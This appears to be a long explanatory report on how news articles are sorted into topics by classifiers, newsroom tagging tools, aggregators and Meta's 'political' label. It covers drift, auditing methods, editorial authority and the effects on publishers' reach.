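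To measure drift, researchers train a model on articles up to a certain date and test it on later ones. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of this kind on HuffPost headlines, with 2015 as the dividing year. Performance fell by an average of 20% across all its tests, which also covered tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. That figure probably overstates the usual decline, because Yao, Choi and colleagues deliberately chose data sets on which models got substantially worse over time. They also kept only the 11 HuffPost categories that appeared in every year, so the test doesn't measure what happens when a new subject needs a new category.

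Sobhy's check on articles from 2022 to 2025 is a limited test of drift. CamemBERT classified 82.1% of them correctly, compared with 86.0% in the original test, but its training articles came mainly from 2018 to 2026, so it had already learned from news of the same years. *Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026) includes a fairer test, in which a model predicts whether a French news article will become part of a new topic. The model scored lower when it could learn only from earlier articles, partly because it then had fewer articles to learn from.

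No study seems to have measured how a news-topic classifier performs in the days after a major event breaks, so the best measurements of sudden change come from other tasks. Brom and Weigang trained a model on voice-assistant commands from 13 of 18 subject areas, then introduced the other five. Among the commands the model was confident enough to handle alone, accuracy fell by 6.0 percentage points. When the researchers instead swapped the labels within two pairs of categories, it fell by 9.5 points. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 23.4% on social media posts about COVID-19, though those models classified emotional tone rather than topic.

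Holzinger and Colletti found that the text and image models with the best scores on data from the training period often got worse fastest, because they relied on specific details that soon went out of date. In news, a minister's name might be an excellent sign of a politics story until the next reshuffle. Models that kept their general-purpose training unchanged started out less accurate but declined more slowly.

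Prompted models have this problem too, since their training also stops at some date, and Kubli warns that language models can fail in surprising ways on material unlike their training data. But they are quicker to correct. An editor can add a sentence about the new virus to the prompt, just as a taxonomist can write a rule, while a fine-tuned model needs new labelled articles.

### House style, languages and neglected subjects

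A classifier can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If one outlet publishes mostly sport and ends every article with the same line, the classifier may learn to treat that line as a sign of sport. It will then do well on that outlet and badly elsewhere.

Brom and Weigang found a clear case of this in a model that sorted Portuguese articles into real and fake news. The model was about 98% accurate, but removing the punctuation from the articles lowered its accuracy by 34 percentage points. It had come to rely on exclamation and quotation marks, which were more common in the fake articles. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because the test articles came from the same source and had the same punctuation patterns. On text without punctuation or capitals, the original model was 61% accurate, while a version retrained on such text reached 93%.

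The evidence for topic labels is more reassuring. *Le Monde* supplied 38% of Sobhy's articles, so the model could easily have learned that newspaper's habits. When Sobhy cut *Le Monde*'s share to match that of the next-largest outlet and tested the model on the four new outlets, macro-F1 was 0.802, compared with 0.799 before the cut. The words that most influenced the model's labels were also about the articles' subjects, and included no outlet names or section headings. Sobhy also masked bylines and outlet names, but this test proves little because only four appeared in the 199 articles.

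Scores for individual outlets still varied widely, from 0.626 for the broadcaster TF1 Info to 0.906 for *Ouest-France*. Part of that gap arises because TF1 Info had no sport articles in the test, and the average counts its sport score as zero. Leaving sport out raises its average to 0.73. The classifier's main weakness on TF1 Info was economy articles, where its F1 score was 0.17.

Economy stories were also hard to classify at new outlets. CamemBERT identified only 52% of the articles that the four outlets had filed under economy, and put most of the rest under society or politics. A person who read 40 of these articles without seeing the outlet or web address agreed with the outlet's choice for only 22. Sobhy takes this as a sign that editors' filing habits cause much of the problem, but notes that 40 articles are too few to show that the classifier can't be improved. Whatever the cause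 of the errors, a publisher that uses the labels to compare how much economic news different outlets run will get the wrong result.

#### Languages

Classifier performance on news varies only modestly across the languages tested. GPT-4o's macro-F1 ranged from 0.702 in Catalan to 0.748 in Slovenian. Small models that Kuzman and Ljubešić trained on one language scored between 0.66 and 0.74 in the others, often matching models trained on those languages. When Sobhy tested their published classifier on French, it scored 0.78 on articles whose predicted topic had an equivalent in the French list. Its developers say it can be used in 100 languages, but these tests cover only five, all European.

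Direct comparisons with English come from outside news. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues found that language models classifying parliamentary speeches by topic scored 3 to 10 points higher in English than in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Small losses in accuracy can matter when a publisher automatically accepts labels above a confidence threshold. Brom and Weigang set a threshold for Jev in English that was meant to guarantee 95% accuracy, then applied it to voice commands in 51 other language versions. Jev reached 95% accuracy in only eight of them. It had exceeded the target by 1.2 points in English, so it missed the target in any language where its accuracy dropped by more than that.

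#### Local outlets and minority subjects

There is very little evidence about local news. *Ouest-France*, the only regional newspaper in Sobhy's collection, had the best score of all 13 outlets, but a language model had supplied the labels for 61% of its articles because their web addresses didn't reveal a section. Those labels may be easier for another program to reproduce than an editor's decisions. Results from one large regional paper are also weak evidence of how well a classifier would work on a village newsletter.

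The evidence on rare subjects is mixed. Weather and religion were rare in Kuzman and Ljubešić's training data and still scored well. Science and technology made up 4.8% of the articles in Sobhy's collection, and in the check on articles from 2022 to 2025 the classifier found only 60% of the science and technology articles. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites work by Stepanova and Ross in which accuracy fell on later data, most of all for the less common classes. Classifiers seem fairly reliable on rare subjects with their own vocabulary but are at risk of missing those that share words with bigger subjects.

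A classifier can fall back on the categories that were most common in training. Brom and Weigang gave their fine-tuned Laya models five categories to choose from but left the headline blank. The models still chose the right category 32% to 37% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, often by picking the option that had been most frequent in training. When the text gives few clues, the same bias would make a classifier more likely to label a labour story as politics. Doubtful cases also end up in broad categories. At the four new outlets, 42% of the articles that CamemBERT labelled society belonged in other categories.

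None of these studies tests whether classifiers misfile stories about ethnic or religious minorities more often than other stories. To find out, a researcher would have to mark which articles are about such groups, since the topic labels don't show this.

### Auditing a classifier

A classifier's published score is a weak guide to how well it will work on a particular publisher's news. Kunjar and colleagues tested how well language models, older programs and trained people could find relevant articles in US coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic and identify how those articles presented the outbreak. People consistently did better than the language models, and smaller models sometimes did too. The researchers always needed some human checking to learn which method suited which task. A publisher can do its own checking in five steps.

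1. Draw a random sample of recent articles that played no part in training. Add extra articles from rare categories, including some that the classifier put elsewhere but nearly placed there. Give these extra articles less weight when calculating overall scores.
2. Have two people label the sample without seeing the outlet, the web address or the classifier's answer. Calculate alpha for each category. If it is low, rewrite the category's description before blaming the program.
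3. Calculate precision and recall for each category, and then separately by outlet, language and date. Leave out categories for which an outlet has no articles.
4. Make a table of which categories the classifier mistakes for which, known as a *confusion matrix*.
5. Repeat the audit with new articles every few months, and also after a major event or a change to the taxonomy. Run the classifier on the old sample each time as well.

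The sample has to be large enough to measure recall for rare categories. If it contains 100 labour articles and the classifier finds 70, the estimated recall is 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. Labour made up less than 2% of the articles that GPT-4o labelled for training, so at that rate a random sample would need more than 5,000 articles to include 100 about labour. The first step therefore adds extra articles from rare categories.

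The table below extends the earlier example of 1,000 articles. Each row shows the articles' actual topic, and each column shows the classifier's label.

| Real topic | Labelled health | Labelled politics | Labelled labour | Labelled other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 70 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 100 |
| Politics | 6 | 170 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| Labour | 9 | 12 | 15 | 4 | 40 |
| Other | 5 | 24 | 5 | 626 | 660 |
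| **Total** | **90** | **220** | **30** | **660** | **1,000** |

The classifier labels 88% of the articles correctly but identifies only 15 of the 40 labour stories. Of the 25 it misses, 21 are under health or politics, where reports such as the one about the hospital strike would end up. The publisher could write a clearer description of labour, add more labelled strike reports to the training data, or allow two labels on one article. Errors can also change a topic's apparent share of the news, as the bottom row shows. Labour falls from 40 articles to 30, which would affect any measure of topic diversity. The total for "other" is still correct, because 34 articles are wrongly included and another 34 are wrongly left out.

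Keeping the old sample helps identify why scores have fallen. If the classifier does as well as before on the old articles but worse on the new ones, the news has probably changed. If its labels for the old articles have changed, someone has altered the model, which is a particular risk when another company runs it.

Occasional spot checks may be too slow to catch a sudden change. One of Brom and Weigang's monitoring programs checked about 25 of the automatically accepted answers in every batch of 500. After new subjects appeared, retraining typically began only after more than 1,900 further items. A publisher with 200 articles a day would wait over nine days, by which time a breaking story might have left the front page.

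## Using the labels in the newsroom

After an audit, a publisher still has to decide whether a person should check each label before the website uses it. At some publishers, journalists confirm every label. Others let software apply labels without review, or have an editor check only the doubtful ones. Newsrooms usually call the labels *tags*, a word that also covers the names of people, places and companies.

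### Suggested tags and automatic tags

Jackson explains in *How tagging makes the digital world go round* that Google's language software used to tag articles in *The Times* of London after publication, without routine checks by newsroom staff. The "Strikes" page mixed reports on industrial action with reports on possible nuclear strikes by North Korea or Russia. At News UK, which publishes *The Times* and *The Sun*, software now suggests tags from a list the company controls, and journalists reject the wrong ones and add any that are missing. To keep the checking short, the software suggests tags only for an article's main subjects, three or four on average. It also highlights ambiguous words such as "Amazon", so that a journalist can choose between the company and the rainforest.

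Jackson says that the mixed-up pages no longer occur, but gives no error rate from before or after the change. Visible mistakes are also an incomplete guide to accuracy, because any reader could spot a missile story on a page about pay disputes, but nobody would notice if a story about a walkout never got the tag and was left off the page.

At *The New York Times*, taxonomists also check the tags that journalists choose. As Parrucci describes it, editors see a relevance score beside each suggested subject and can search the full list for tags the software missed. Taxonomists then read a selection of the day's articles, looking for missing or unnecessary tags, and rewrite the rules that produced bad suggestions. They send the newsroom a daily report with tips and examples of good tagging.

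Many publishers treat tagging as a chore. BBC News groups it with transcription and translation as repetitive work that AI can reduce, according to the newsletter What's New in Publishing. In internal surveys, journalists at dmg media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, said they wanted AI for such administrative tasks. Henriksson (2026), in *How dmg media is building an AI ‘foundational layer’ for the newsroom*, describes the resulting set of tools, Mail iQ. One tool suggests tags, search headlines and web addresses when a journalist files an article, and a person has to validate the suggestions. By April 2026, the whole US office and some UK staff were using this tool. Henriksson reports a time saving only for a different tool, which drafts social media posts. Chris Clemo, dmg media's director of innovation, said a post used to take about five minutes and now takes less than one.

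The Indian publisher The Hindu Group has gone further towards automatic tagging. Its staff used to apply IPTC tags by hand to 700 to 750 articles a day. Geneea, which sold the group its new software, interviews the group's chief technology officer, Suresh Vijayaraghavan, in *Inside The Hindu's Shift to Automated Semantic Tagging* (2025). His first reason for the change is consistency, since two people may tag the same article differently and someone on deadline may forget a tag. He gives no measured results and doesn't say who can overrule a wrong tag.

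### Which labels to check

A publisher can accept the labels that the classifier is most confident about and have editors check the rest. Suppose a large publisher puts out 2,000 articles a day. Checking every label at 30 seconds each would take almost 17 hours of staff time. The publisher instead sets a confidence threshold and automatically accepts the 1,400 labels above it. An audit finds that 4% of these are wrong, so 56 wrong labels go out every day. Editors spend five hours checking the other 600.

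The true number of errors will be higher, because editors also miss some. If a quarter of the 600 suggestions were wrong and editors let one in ten of those through, another 15 wrong labels would go out. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, cites studies in which people relied too heavily on a system's recommendations. An editor who has just approved 200 correct suggestions may not look closely at the next one.

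The 4% error rate also doesn't show which topics the errors affect. Suppose 50 of the 1,400 articles are really about labour. The table compares two ways the same 56 errors could be distributed across topics.

| | Labour articles | Other articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels accepted automatically | 50 | 1,350 | 1,400 |
| Wrong labels, if errors fall evenly | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Wrong labels, if half fall on labour | 28 | 28 | 56 |

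In the last row, more than half of these labour stories are filed under another topic, while the error rate for everything else is about 2%. Readers who follow the labour page would miss most of the stories that belong there, but an editor who watches the overall error rate would see no difference between the two cases.

Raising the threshold for every topic would take up a lot of editors' time and might not fix this, because a classifier can give the health label a high confidence score on a story about a hospital strike. A less time-consuming rule would send editors any article for which labour is one of the classifier's two most likely topics. If the rule adds 120 articles to the queue, editors need one more hour a day to check them. If those articles include 24 of the 28 mislabelled labour stories and editors correct them all, the number of wrong labels accepted automatically falls from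 56 to 32.

The acceptable error rate also depends on how the publisher uses the label. A phone alert reaches readers within seconds, so it makes sense to have someone check the label that triggers it. A label used only in the archive can wait for a weekly correction.

Automatic acceptance saves many publishers little time. Checking 750 articles a day at 30 seconds each takes a little over six hours. The Hindu Group has more than 750 editorial staff, so this would come to about half a minute per person. Vijayaraghavan's other reason, that software can tag in far more detail than people can, is a better argument for automation at a publisher of that size.

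### Section pages and archives

Once articles have reliable tags, software can fill a page with the latest articles on a topic. When Jackson was writing, *The Times* planned to replace its 11 section pages with 60 narrower ones, too many for editors to keep arranging by hand. The Hindu Group's financial daily, *Business Line*, tags articles with the names of listed companies, so a reader who opens a story about a company also sees the paper's other coverage of it.

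The Hindu Group's staff also use what Vijayaraghavan calls functional tags, which mark an article as breaking news, as free or subscriber-only, or as suitable for a newsletter. The newsletter system picks up tagged articles automatically. These tags record decisions about how to publish an article, which a classifier can't determine from the text.

Archive search depends less on topic labels than it used to. Ponsford (2026) reports in *AI in the newsroom at Reuters, Reach, Independent and Metropolis* that *The Independent* has converted its 40-year archive into a form that software can search by meaning. An AI agent tells journalists when the paper has covered a subject before and offers background, which they can choose to use. This kind of search could find a report that nurses "walked off the wards" even if nobody had tagged it as a strike. The paper's chief executive, Christian Broughton,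 said that editors who make full use of its AI tools are "six times more economically productive" than those who don't. That figure covers all the paper's AI tools, and the editors who adopted them may already have been more productive.

Labels are still better for counting. A search by meaning ranks articles by how closely they match, with no natural cutoff between labour stories and other stories. Counting the strikes the paper covered in 1995 requires a yes-or-no decision for each article.

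Stibo DX, a publishing-software company, argues in *Making sense of content* that tags for readers need precision and editorial control, while analysts who track trends need every mention. News UK chose to serve readers, so its system does not tag passing mentions, which Jackson says nobody there has yet needed. A count of strike coverage based on these tags would therefore miss a budget report with two paragraphs on a threatened rail strike.

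Broadcasters face similar choices with film and sound. FIAT/IFTA, an international association of television archives, held a seminar on AI in Cardiff in May 2025. In the preface to its *Changing Sceneries, Changing Roles Part XII*, the organisers call human validation essential and leave open who owns the descriptions that AI produces. Ownership could matter to a broadcaster that wants to keep 20 years of labels when it changes supplier.

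### Two interview studies

The company cases come mostly from people with a reason to speak well of their systems. Anonymous interviews with staff can produce franker answers, but researchers have usually asked about AI or automation in general.

The largest of these studies, *Rationalisation of the news* (Simon, 2025), draws on interviews with 143 people, including reporters, editors, engineers and product managers, at 34 leading publishers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Simon found publishers using AI at every stage from gathering news to distributing it, mainly to do existing work faster, better or on a larger scale. The interviewees thought the effects were real, but Simon does not estimate their size. He conducted 121 of the interviews before 2023, when few newsrooms were using large language models.

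Simon lists automated tagging among the uses of AI, but the findings don't cover how publishers choose labels, how often journalists correct them or what happens when a label is wrong. The study is good evidence that AI had spread through large news organisations, but it provides very limited evidence about categorisation.

van Drunen and Fechner (2022), in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in an Automated Media System*, interviewed 13 people in the Netherlands, the UK and Germany in 2021. Six were data journalists, whose concerns were mostly about getting and checking data sets. The other seven managed or worked on systems that personalise news, and one of them spoke directly about categories. This editor, at a national daily, said that "you need an editor to classify what is what", because an algorithm would struggle with the nuances on its own. The remark shows that one experienced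 editor considered categorisation editorial work. Neither study tests whether an editor's involvement makes the labels more accurate.

### Do traffic reports change what editors commission?

Labels let a publisher count its readers by topic, and a common worry is that these counts lead editors to commission more of what is already popular. This can happen only if the publisher produces the counts, editors use them, and using them shifts commissioning towards popular topics.

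*The New York Times* uses tags to track its coverage by topic. Jackson explains that News UK has to analyse its election articles separately to tell how its election coverage is doing. Vijayaraghavan expects automatic tags to show The Hindu Group which subjects engage readers and where its coverage has gaps.

Newsrooms clearly use audience figures, but it is less clear that they use them by topic. One of Simon's interviewees described trying each day to understand which stories do well and "how we can repeat that success". An interviewee in van Drunen and Fechner's study thought it worth paying to keep control of the company's dashboards because the news desk relied on them for its decisions. Neither mentioned totals by topic, and a news desk decides not only what to commission but also where to put a story and when to publish it.

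The evidence that figures change commissioning is much weaker, though an editor who wants to repeat a success may well order a similar story. Another of Simon's interviewees said that when a story near the top of the page did worse than expected, "it is up to [the editors in charge] to say that doesn't matter", but that example is about placement. Mail iQ comes closer to commissioning because it uses past performance data and live trends to suggest timely material for journalists to add to their articles. Henriksson doesn't report how often journalists accept the suggestions or whether the paper's mix of topics has changed.

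Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after comparison showing that topic reports moved a newsroom's output towards popular subjects. Simon warns that a focus on engagement could push news towards sensationalism and away from public interests that are harder to measure. This is a reasonable concern based on earlier research, but Simon's interviews didn't measure this effect.

The direction of any change would also depend on how the report presents the figures. Suppose that in one month a publisher runs 400 politics articles, which get 4 million views, and 20 labour articles, which get 300,000. Politics looks far more popular by total views, but labour articles average 15,000 views each, compared with 10,000 for politics. An editor who saw those averages might reasonably commission more labour articles, so reporting views per article could help a neglected topic.

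Wrong labels can reverse the result. Suppose three of the labour articles were about a national strike and had 50,000 views each, and the classifier put them under politics. Labour would be left with 17 articles averaging about 8,800 views, while the politics average would rise to about 10,300. The editor would conclude that labour stories do worse than politics stories, even though readers' behaviour had not changed. Three mistakes in 420 articles would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy score.

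If editors keep labour stories low on the home page, few people will see them, and the report will make the topic look unpopular. An editor who cuts labour coverage because of the report would be reacting partly to the paper's own layout.

A publisher could test the claim by giving topic reports to some desks but not others for several months, then comparing what each desk commissions. People, or an unchanged version of the classifier, would have to label the articles from before and during the test. Without such a test, the claim depends on a plausible chain of events with good evidence for only the early steps.

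### Do editors lose authority?

Researchers disagree about whether automation takes decisions away from editors. Sorrentino and colleagues define editorial authority as a combination of the right to decide what to publish, recognised standing to say what is true, and responsibility for the result. They argue that some of this authority is moving to language models, as journalists defer to their output, and some to the platforms and suppliers that newsrooms depend on. Simon also thinks AI strengthens technology companies, because they control much of the technology and set the terms for using it. Van Drunen (2021), in *Editorial independence in an automated media system*, adds that engineers and business departments inside the publisher also gain influence.

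In *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion from 13 interviews in Dutch media. They found journalists writing guidelines, trying out tools and judging their limits, and argue that journalists' authority is adapting to AI and isn't necessarily eroding. However, their interviewees included innovation managers as well as editors and journalists, and managers are likely to describe a change they are responsible for as under control.

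Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, suggest how both accounts could be partly right. Their 16 interviewees in Europe and the Asia-Pacific were willing to let AI change a story's form but wanted to keep control of its meaning. But the AI tools they used for research affected which sources they found, and they mostly treated any gaps as technical faults. Yu and colleagues conclude that journalists remain responsible for results that they can't fully see or control. The study is about generative AI, but something similar can happen with labels. A reporter who approves a "politics" tag may not know that it keeps the story off the labour page or affects what advertisers will pay.

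Who controls topic labels depends on the decision. At News UK, an outside company's software suggests tags for each article, and a journalist has the final say. But only a small group from the audience and search teams can approve new tags. A reporter who thinks "climate finance" deserves its own tag can propose it, and someone whose job is to attract readers will help decide. This shifts influence to the audience and search teams rather than to engineers or suppliers. Journalists at *The Times* have also regained some authority, since they now check tags that Google's software used to assign unsupervised.

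Newspaper indexers, and later the staff who coded stories at Reuters, labelled news for decades, and many editors never decided how the archive would file their stories. Any claim that editors have lost control of labels must take this history into account. But unlike in the past, the labels now affect what readers see on the day of publication.

This helps explain a disagreement among van Drunen and Fechner's interviewees. One manager accepted that editors would no longer choose what each reader saw first in a personalised section, and didn't consider this a threat to their autonomy because they still decided what to write. Many journalists, however, regard placing stories as part of their job. A publisher that fills 60 pages from unchecked tags gives up a good deal of editorial authority if that authority covers what readers are likely to see, but very little if it covers only what the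 newsroom publishes.

Company structure can matter as much as the technology. Another interviewee in the same study said the data science team was part of engineering. According to the interviewee, senior staff there wanted editorial input but didn't think it had to come from anyone senior, because they saw personalisation as "a data science problem". The interviewee blamed this on "the accident of internal organisation" and thought teams placed between departments struck a better balance.

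Publishers can also limit a supplier's influence. In van Drunen and Fechner's study, a public service broadcaster or similar organisation had written its editorial values into the contract for its recommendation software, and was building its own. Another organisation had spent heavily to gain control of its dashboards after years of depending on others. Small publishers can rarely afford this, so van Drunen expects them to rely more on outside companies. Simon's study can't show whether they do, because it left out local and regional news organisations.

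A journalist's final say may mean less as newsrooms automate more of their work. Kahn (2026), in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, reports that publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy use AI systems to research, write and fact-check stories and to manage newsroom workflows. A reporter who has spent a day covering a hospital strike knows whether "health" is the wrong tag, but an editor who first sees the story when approving it and its suggested tags has much less to go on.

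## How aggregators and social platforms sort other publishers' news

When Google News, Apple News or Facebook recategorises a publisher's article, the journalists who wrote it may never learn which topic it was assigned. A reporter at *The Times* who sees the wrong tag on a strike report can remove it in seconds. If an aggregator makes the same mistake, the reporter has to notice it, find out whom to tell and hope that the aggregator corrects it.

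### What publishers can decide for themselves

Google News used to let publishers do some of the sorting. Google News Initiative's *Get started on Google News with Publisher Center* describes the old procedure. A publisher chose a category for the whole publication, such as "News & Politics". It then created sections for its Google News page, such as local news, business or sport, and gave Google a web address for each. A newspaper with a labour desk could add a labour section.

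Google began to phase this out in April 2024. According to Google's *An update on publication pages*, publishers that had already built a page could keep customising it until early 2025. Google (2025) then announced that software would generate every publication page from late March, without using the feeds and web addresses publishers had submitted. It wanted to save publishers work and give readers a simpler product. The change doesn't affect which articles can appear in Google News, but the newspaper's labour section is gone, and some publications may have no page.

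Google says people saw content from over 145,000 sources on Google News in a single month, and no human editors pick the stories. If each source published one article a day, checking every topic label for 30 seconds would take about 150 people working full time. Many sources publish far more than that, so Google could realistically check only a sample. Google doesn't explain in its guide to story selection what categories the software uses or how it assigns one to an article.

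Before the 2025 change, publishers could also label their articles by type. Google's *Publisher Center overview* lists the labels as opinion, satire, user-generated content and blogs, and says they don't affect search rank. An editor could use these labels to mark a piece on a hospital strike as opinion, but not to mark its subject as labour.

Apple gives publishers more control, at least within their own pages, called channels. It allows up to 25 sections in a channel and recommends six to eight, according to *About channels and sections in News Publisher*. One is the default section, which holds the channel's main content. The *News Publisher User Guide* also covers editing, hiding and deleting articles, and marking them as AI-generated or syndicated. A publisher that puts the strike report in the wrong section can fix the mistake without asking Apple.

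The choice of section has affected personalised recommendations as well as the channel page. Griggs (2016), a member of the Apple News team, explained in *Getting Published in Apple News*, a talk for publishers, that the personalised "For You" feed drew only on each channel's default section. If a publisher filed the strike report only under health, "For You" could not show it to anyone, however much labour news they read. Apple's current guide to sections doesn't mention this rule.

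Apple News also had topics that combined articles from many publishers, and Griggs said there were hundreds of thousands of these topics. They are separate from a publisher's own sections, and Apple's guide to sections doesn't explain how an article gets into a topic. If a publisher moves a strike report from the health section of its channel to the labour section, that may therefore not change the topics under which other readers find it.

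Publishers have few obvious ways to contest the topic an aggregator assigns to an article. Google's notice about the 2025 change and its guide to story selection mention no way to see an article's topic or dispute it. A publisher could rewrite the headline to make the subject clearer, but would then have to look for the article in the app to see whether this had worked. In a personalised section, the editor may not see what other readers see.

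### Audits of news apps

Aggregators and social platforms reveal little about how they sort news, so researchers have tried to infer it from what the services show people. In a *sock-puppet audit*, researchers create accounts with different characteristics and compare what each is shown. In a *crowdsourced audit*, they ask real users to record what appears on their screens.

Early audits mostly looked for filter bubbles, in which personalisation gives people widely different pictures of the world. In *Polarisation via Search*, Bruns, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) consider this fear debunked, citing several studies, including one by Haim and colleagues (2018). That study used a small number of artificial Google accounts with different personas or interests. It tested both interests that users state and interests that Google infers from their behaviour. Inferred interests had small effects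 on the diversity of content in Google News, and the researchers found no other support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. However, they found that Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others with large audiences.

An audit that compares artificial accounts can't detect a mistake that affects all users equally. If Google's software filed every hospital strike under politics, all the accounts would receive the same misfiled stories, and the comparison would show no difference between them.

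In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) examined two sections of Apple News, the algorithmically selected Trending Stories and the editor-selected Top Stories. They compared 83 screenshots that users had taken at the same time and found very little personalisation in Trending Stories. Using artificial accounts in different places, they also found no sign that the section adapted to location. Over 62 days, they collected 3,144 stories from Trending Stories and 1,268 from Top Stories. The editors used a more diverse and evenly balanced set of sources and chose more news about policy and international events, while the algorithm chose more about celebrities and entertainment. Trending Stories is presumably meant to show what is popular, so this difference doesn't mean that algorithms always favour light news.

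Both audits are out of date. Google has taken over publishers' pages since the 2018 study, and it currently personalises several sections using people's activity on its services and on YouTube. The Apple results describe the app as it was before 2020, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the current version.

The newest audit, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026), used the internal logs of a different mobile news app from January to June 2026, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. Where the app had logged a recommendation list for the day, only 11.3% of clicks were on articles in it, compared with 9.1% for a baseline drawn from the same day's pool of articles. Many clicks came from elsewhere in the app, including headlines, category tabs, search and notifications. A category label can therefore affect what people read even if the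 recommender doesn't use it, because the label determines which tab an article appears under.

Park also compared the categories that people clicked on with those in their recommendations, using equal numbers of articles. Among the 251 users with enough data, clicks scored 0.082 higher on a concentration index that sums the squares of the categories' shares. That is about the difference between reading four categories equally (0.25) and reading three equally (0.33). The recommendations thus covered a broader mix of categories than the articles people opened, though the logs don't show which recommendations appeared on screen. Park took the categories from the app's records, so any labelling errors would affect both the clicks and the recommendations.

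None of these audits reports how often an aggregator puts an article under the wrong topic. An outsider could estimate precision by collecting articles from a topic page and having two people label them. Recall is harder to estimate, because the articles that should be on the page could be anywhere in the service or missing altogether. A researcher could take 500 articles that publishers had filed under labour and search for each one in the app.

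### Meta's "political" label

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has used a topic label to show people less political content. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) announced the first tests in February 2021, and Meta added updates to the post until 2025. The company said it was responding to users who had said they didn't want politics to take over their feeds. The first tests exempted official government content and COVID-19 information from health authorities, but not news publishers. A newspaper's report on a hospital strike could therefore have lost reach, while a government department's statement on the same strike would have been exempt.

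| Date | What Meta did |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Began tests on a small share of users in Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States |
| August 2021 | Started giving less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts, and announced tests in Costa Rica, Sweden, Spain and Ireland |
| July 2022 | Applied the changes worldwide |
| April 2023 | Was using comments to help decide whether a post was political, and taking steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row |
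| 2024 | Recommended political content on Instagram and Threads only to users who chose to see it |
| September 2024 | Began adding a political content setting to Facebook |
| January 2025 | Announced that it would relax the policy |

#### What counted as political

Meta defined political content broadly. Pixel Envy's *Meta Still Cannot Explain Which Posts Are ‘Political’* quotes a spokesperson who told CNN that the definition covered content "likely to be about topics related to government or elections", such as posts about laws, elections and social topics. Oliver Darcy, the CNN journalist who had asked, objected that "social topics" could include a great deal. Techdirt's *Meta’s Plans To Downplay Political Content Is, Itself, A Political Decision* makes a similar objection, noting that subjects such as the environment, healthcare and libraries are political only in some contexts.

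The hospital strike report would probably have met Meta's definition, since it concerns a government pay policy. Readers could also have influenced the label once Meta began considering comments. If they argued about the health minister under a report on hospital waiting times, their comments might have made the post look political, even though the publisher hadn't changed it.

#### How the label lowered a post

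Once Meta's software had classified a post as political, the ranking system scored it differently. The feed multiplies each prediction about a reader's response by a weight and adds up the results. Meta hasn't published the weights, so the example below uses invented numbers.

| Predicted response to the strike report | Chance | Ordinary weight | Ordinary points | Political weight | Political points |
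|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader comments | 20% | 10 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Reader shares it | 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Reader finds it worthwhile | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | | | **4.5** | | **2.1** |

The strike report would appear above a recipe with 3.0 points if the software classified the report as health news, but below it if the software chose politics. The real system also gave more weight to the chance that a reader would respond negatively to a political post, which could lower that post's score further.

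This change affected posts from pages that people already followed. Meta separately limited recommendations, which are posts from accounts that a person doesn't follow. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the company intended to avoid recommending political content. In 2024, Instagram and Threads made such recommendations opt-in.

#### The reversal and the present policy

In January 2025, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that it had proved "impractical to draw a red line" around political content, which Instagram and Threads would start recommending again. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* describes the reversal as one of several changes at Meta that looked like attempts to win favour with Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The difficulty Mosseri described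 was also real, and critics had already raised it about Meta's definition of political content.

Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, says that the company will treat political content "more like other types of content" and may recommend it from accounts people don't follow. Users can still ask to see less of it, which requires Meta's software to keep classifying posts as political, even though the label now has less effect by default.

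Meta's updates and its current policy describe controls for users. Neither mentions a way for a publisher to find out that Facebook has labelled a post political, or to appeal the label. A publisher can see its reach fall, but a weak headline could also cause that.

### What happened to publishers on Facebook

In August 2021, Meta warned that its changes to Facebook's algorithm would affect public affairs content more broadly and might affect publishers' traffic. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*. They collected 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news outlets from January 2016 to February 2025 and counted reactions, such as likes, as a substitute for views. The average fell from about 2,400 reactions per post in the year to March 2021 to about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024,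 a drop of 78%, although the outlets posted about as often as before. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, including Walmart, the NFL and Netflix, rose by 78%.

Reactions to news nearly doubled, from about 630 per post to 1,190, around the time Meta announced the reversal. This makes it less likely that people had simply lost interest in news. The recovery was limited to outlets with low or medium quality ratings, and Talaga and colleagues can't tell whether Meta's new policy or the start of Trump's second term explains that.

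The study is strong evidence that news outlets lost visibility on Facebook, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the political label. It counts all the outlets' posts, whatever their subject. Meta also blocked news in Canada in 2023 and closed Facebook's news tab in 2024, either of which could have reduced reactions. The comparison is also imperfect because restaurants, shops and sports leagues may have gained attention as the pandemic eased, while interest in news fell from its peak. Before 2021, however, reactions to the two groups had followed similar trends.

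The loss on Facebook also doesn't seem to have caused a similar loss of readers overall. Talaga and colleagues found that the number of monthly visitors to some of the same outlets' websites stayed fairly stable.

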